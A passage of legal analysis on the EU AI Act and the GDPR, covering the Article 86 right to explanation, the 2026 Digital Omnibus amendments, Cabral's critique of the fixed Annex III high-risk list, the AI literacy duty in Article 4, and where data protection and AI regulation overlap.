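The AI Act has its own right to explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions that deployers base on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

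Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. Suppose an employee at Rui's bank treats the score as one factor among several and makes a real decision about the loan. Article 22 GDPR, on which the right that CK won depends, would probably not apply. Article 86 could still apply, because Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Rui would have to ask the bank, which may know little about how the firm's model works and would depend on what the firm had told it.

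Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Partly for this reason, AlgoSoc thinks it has limited practical significance. That is fair for fully automated decisions, particularly since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but Article 86 adds more when a person makes the final decision with help from AI.

Lisbon Public Law warns of gaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, because some automated decisions do not involve high-risk systems and some high-risk systems do not make automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. In many of these cases one law covers what the other leaves out, but in some neither applies. For example, if an employee at a car insurer uses an AI estimate to help set a premium, the decision is not fully automated, and Annex III of the AI Act covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

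### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

The "Digital Omnibus on AI", which took effect in July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change Articles 15, 17 or 22 GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission published a separate Digital Omnibus proposal that would amend the GDPR. The Parliament and the Council can change that proposal, and it has no legal effect until they adopt it.

The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed, and would specify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Lenders could then justify automated refusals more easily, but they would still have to let people contest them. This right to contest was the Court's main reason for recognising a right to explanation.

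The Commission's proposal would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, but it would keep the wording in Article 15 on which CK relied. A company might claim that a rejected borrower abuses the right by requesting data to gather evidence for a lawsuit. The borrower could answer that the GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision. The proposal would also leave Article 17 unchanged but narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. The narrower definition could affect erasure more than a change to Article 17 would, since a company that holds a dataset without names might argue that it has no personal data to erase.

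## How the AI Act classifies risk and fits with data protection law

Cabral criticised the proposed AI Act's main options in a 2021 assessment in EU Law Live, according to VdA, whose notice does not list his criticisms. After the Act came into force, he argued in a 2025 *Nordic Journal* article that a fixed list is a poor way to decide which AI systems are high-risk, because the Commission can update it only within narrow limits.

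That decision matters because the developer of a system that is not high-risk has few duties under the Act, and often none.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product safety laws in Annex I, and if that law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of where such components are used.

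The second route is Annex III, which lists 25 uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under education, for example, it includes software used to decide university admissions or monitor students for cheating during tests, but not software that helps a teacher plan lessons.

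Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that puts CVs into a standard format for a recruiter might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The provider makes this judgement itself, and must document it and register the system in an EU database.

### The gap outside the eight areas

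Article 7 lets the Commission update Annex III quickly. The Commission can add a use by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The new use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also tighten or loosen the exemptions in Article 6(3).

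None of these powers lets the Commission add a ninth area. Cabral calls this "one very strong shortcoming", because a system in a new field could stay outside the high-risk rules for years even if it were obviously dangerous.

In a hypothetical case, not taken from Cabral, a company sells a text-only companion chatbot that lonely adults use for hours every evening. Researchers find that it makes some users dependent and discourages them from seeking medical help. Annex III lists emotion recognition, but the Act defines that as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and this chatbot receives only text. Companionship does not fit the other seven areas either, so the Commission could not add the chatbot to the list by delegated act, however strong the evidence of harm.

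Other rules would still apply, as Cabral acknowledges in a footnote about unlisted systems generally. The company must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The Act bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The GDPR applies to the conversations. But the AI Act would not require the company to assess and reduce the chatbot's risks before launch, which is the main purpose of the high-risk rules.

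Legislators could add a ninth area by amending the Act. Cabral considers this slow and risky, because it may reopen the whole law to negotiation. He notes that even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. Legislators could also attach the change to another law on a related subject, or bring the system under product safety law, but he thinks using product safety law could be costly and unnecessary for some systems.

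### A test in place of the list

Cabral would have each provider assess how much risk its system poses to people's fundamental rights, and the result would decide whether the system is high-risk. The uses now listed in Annex III, such as ranking CVs, could still be presumed high-risk, and a provider could rebut that presumption only on the grounds in Article 6(3). The product safety route would stay as it is.

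Cabral suggests adapting the Act's existing fundamental rights impact assessment to serve as the test. It would need substantial changes. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, currently carry it out for systems already classified as high-risk. They describe whom the system could harm and what they will do about it, but the assessment has no threshold for passing. Cabral does not propose one, and without it two providers of almost identical chatbots could reach opposite conclusions.

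The GDPR has a similar procedure, which Cabral thinks partly inspired the one in the AI Act. Since 2018, controllers have had to judge for themselves whether their plans are likely to put people at high risk. If so, they must carry out a data protection impact assessment and look for ways to lower the risk. If the risk remains high, they must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

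He also argues that the test would benefit businesses. A company that spends years developing a product could run the test at the start and know roughly how the product would be classified, whereas under the list, legislators might add the product after its launch. He gives the example of general-purpose AI models, for which legislators created a new category of duties while the Act was under negotiation. This half of his case is weaker, because a test protects a company from changes to the list but exposes it to the risk that an authority will disagree with its assessment. The test also might not have helped with general-purpose models, since legislators wanted separate rules for them and not just a longer list of high-risk systems.

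### Can providers classify their own systems?

Cabral considers three objections, and the most serious is that his proposal gives power to the companies the Act is supposed to control. The maker of the companion chatbot would save a lot of money by concluding that its product is not high-risk.

Cabral first answers that the presumption would preserve the protection people have now. This is right for uses already on the list, because the grounds for escaping the high-risk rules would stay the same. Self-classification could also hardly make things worse for people affected by unlisted uses. The chatbot is outside the high-risk rules now, so a dishonest assessment would leave its users with the same protection they have now. The objection therefore does not defeat the proposal, but it suggests that the benefits would be smaller than Cabral expects, because they depend on honest assessments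 in the cases where no presumption applies.

He also answers that cooperation with providers and proper enforcement would greatly reduce the danger. This assumes that authorities have the staff and knowledge to check. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 partly because member states had been late in setting up those authorities. An authority would also need to know that an unlisted system exists. The Act already requires providers who claim an exemption under Article 6(3) to document their reasoning and register the system. Cabral does not propose a similar duty for borderline unlisted systems, though one would make his answer much stronger.

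His last answer is that a provider whose system is not on a fixed list has little reason to make it safer. Under a test, a provider close to the threshold might add safeguards to stay below it. The chatbot company, for example, might limit session length or direct distressed users to a doctor. But the same incentive could lead it to understate the risks, so someone outside the company would still have to read the assessment.

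The second objection is that the Commission would lose its power to adapt the list. Cabral replies that this power is already inadequate, that the Commission could amend the presumptions through a quick procedure, and that non-binding guidance could help providers apply the test.

He largely concedes the third objection, that changing the system now would create the uncertainty he wants to avoid. He thinks legislators should have adopted a test during the original negotiations, but companies were already preparing for the Act as it stood, so he wrote that he could not defend an immediate amendment. He would wait for the Commission's review of the eight areas, due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, or until legislators otherwise had to reopen the Act to add an area.

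### The 2026 amendments and guidelines

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. Cabral had joined the Commission two months before the proposal, but his Ciência Vitae record lists no role in it.

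The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

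A system on the market before the new dates does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For example, a company could launch CV-ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Cabral had expected such exemptions to be temporary in many cases, because most software changes often.

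The amendments also clarified that AI serving only convenience or performance does not have a safety function, though it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. None of the 47 recitals describes a new area in Annex III or a change to the Commission's power under Article 7, so the gap Cabral identified appears to remain.

The Omnibus is mixed evidence for his view of the legislative process. It took less than eight months, much faster than his Cybersecurity Act example. Legislators also used it to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so they can evidently respond to a new danger when they want to. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026. But they were working against the August 2026 deadline, and most of the changes eased the requirements on companies, so a proposal to impose high-risk duties on a new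 industry might move more slowly. The Omnibus also covered bans, deadlines, staff training, sensitive data and the AI Office's powers, which supports his warning that an amendment rarely stays small.

The delay also complicates Cabral's timetable. If the first review of the eight areas still takes place by August 2028, the Commission will have only eight months' experience of the Annex III duties, instead of the two years the original dates allowed.

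On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to explain the existing list. The draft gives the Commission's interpretation of the main concepts and examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Act had required guidelines by 2 February, as datalawgy pointed out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

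The need for such guidelines partly supports Cabral's doubt that a list provides much legal certainty in practice. A provider may know that Annex III includes recruitment and still be unsure whether its scheduling tool counts. Guidelines can answer many such questions, but they cannot add the companion chatbot to the list.

### The duty to train staff

In its original form, Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. This duty appears among the Act's general provisions, separate from the rules on risk levels, and refers simply to "AI systems". That suggests that even a shop whose only AI is a spam filter must train its employees.

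In his February 2025 post on EU Law Analysis, Cabral argues that the AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers only prohibited systems, high-risk systems and those with specific transparency duties, such as chatbots. Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks, "taking into account their respective rights and obligations" under the Act. The Act creates no rights or obligations for a spam filter, so Cabral concludes that the definition cannot apply to one, and neither can Article 4, which depends on the definition. His 2025 manuscript on SSRN addresses the same question.

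The wording does not go that far. Taking someone's obligations into account normally means adjusting for whatever obligations they have, and a person with none can still learn what AI does badly. The definition also includes awareness of the harm AI can cause, which makes sense without any specific legal duty. The argument is also partly circular, because Article 4 is itself an obligation under the Act, and the shop has no obligations concerning its spam filter only if we already assume that Article 4 does not apply.

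A better argument for Cabral's view, which the post does not use, is that Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct for all AI systems and lists promoting AI literacy among their possible aims. A voluntary commitment would be less necessary if the duty already applied to everyone. But this is not decisive, because a voluntary code can also go beyond a legal minimum.

Legislators have since taken the broader view. In recital 8 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe the original Article 4 as an obligation on "all providers and deployers of AI systems". The Council had used the same words in an earlier document. A recital written in 2026 cannot settle what the 2024 text meant, and the definition in Article 3(56) has not changed, so Cabral's argument can still be made, though a company would be unwise to rely on it.

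It would also gain little by doing so, because the AI literacy duty is now lighter. The Commission had proposed replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Legislators kept it but now require only measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* lists the new version among the provisions that apply to all AI systems. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. A short note on how to spot a wrongly filtered email might well be enough for the shop.

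Cabral's argument about enforcement was stronger. The fines in Article 99(3) to (5) did not cover breaches of Article 4, which he called "a strange scenario" for a legal obligation. Authorities could use other powers, and member states could introduce their own penalties, but he warned that this would lead to different rules in different countries. He also doubted that authorities would prioritise a duty that legislators had not thought worth a fine.

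Cabral also pointed out that a company not covered by the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act may still have to train its staff. Under the GDPR, a controller must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, and it can hardly do so if its employees paste customers' medical details into a chatbot. Unlike the literacy duty, this duty does not depend on how the AI Act classifies the chatbot, because it concerns the data. Cabral recommended involving the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on the GDPR, in deciding what training it needs.

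### Where the GDPR and the AI Act meet

Cabral wrote his doctoral thesis on how the two laws interact. Ciência Vitae lists the thesis title but not his conclusions. It lists only the title of the book still in press, *Proteção de Dados e Inteligência Artificial*.

The basic rule, in Article 2(7) of the AI Act, is that data protection law continues to apply and the Act changes it only where specified. Some compliance work under the two laws overlaps. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers may need both a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the Act allows it to use the first to cover part of the second.

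The two laws can also differ on what counts as risky. The companion chatbot is not high-risk under the AI Act, but its users may discuss their health, sex lives or religion. The GDPR treats such information as especially sensitive, and a company that collects it on a large scale must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The company would therefore already have to examine some of the risks that Cabral's test is meant to reveal. But this assessment focuses on the use of personal data, so it might miss a harm such as emotional dependence.

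Testing for discrimination creates a more direct conflict. An employer that wants to check whether its CV-ranking software rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority may need data on their ethnicity, which the GDPR prohibits it from using unless a specific exception applies. The original AI Act included such an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it, in a new Article 4a, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The employer can now run the test itself if it is strictly necessary and neither anonymised nor synthetic data would be enough.

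The safeguards bar the employer from passing the ethnicity data to anyone else, so it could find the bias but not send the applicants' records to the developer who can fix it. It could presumably report the overall rejection rates. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If a developer has used such data to retrain a model, this raises the question from "Forgetful AI" of whether deleting the dataset is enough.

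Several of Cabral's Portuguese works apply the two laws to the state. Besides the 2023 chapter on courts, Ciência Vitae lists a 2021 article on how the proposed AI Act might affect public bodies and a 2021 chapter, written with Rui Gordete Almeida, on what people can do when a public authority breaks data protection rules.

The final Act covers many uses of AI by public bodies. Annex III includes software used to decide who is eligible for benefits, help officials examine asylum claims or help judges research and interpret the law. Before using most of these systems, a public body must also assess their effect on fundamental rights.

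Courts have to be independent of the authorities that would normally supervise them, so under the GDPR a data protection authority cannot supervise how a court uses personal data when deciding cases. Under the AI Act, the same authority may be responsible for checking the AI system that a judge uses, though it must not interfere with the judge's work. It could therefore investigate whether the developer had tested the software properly, but not whether the judge was right to enter a witness's medical records into it.
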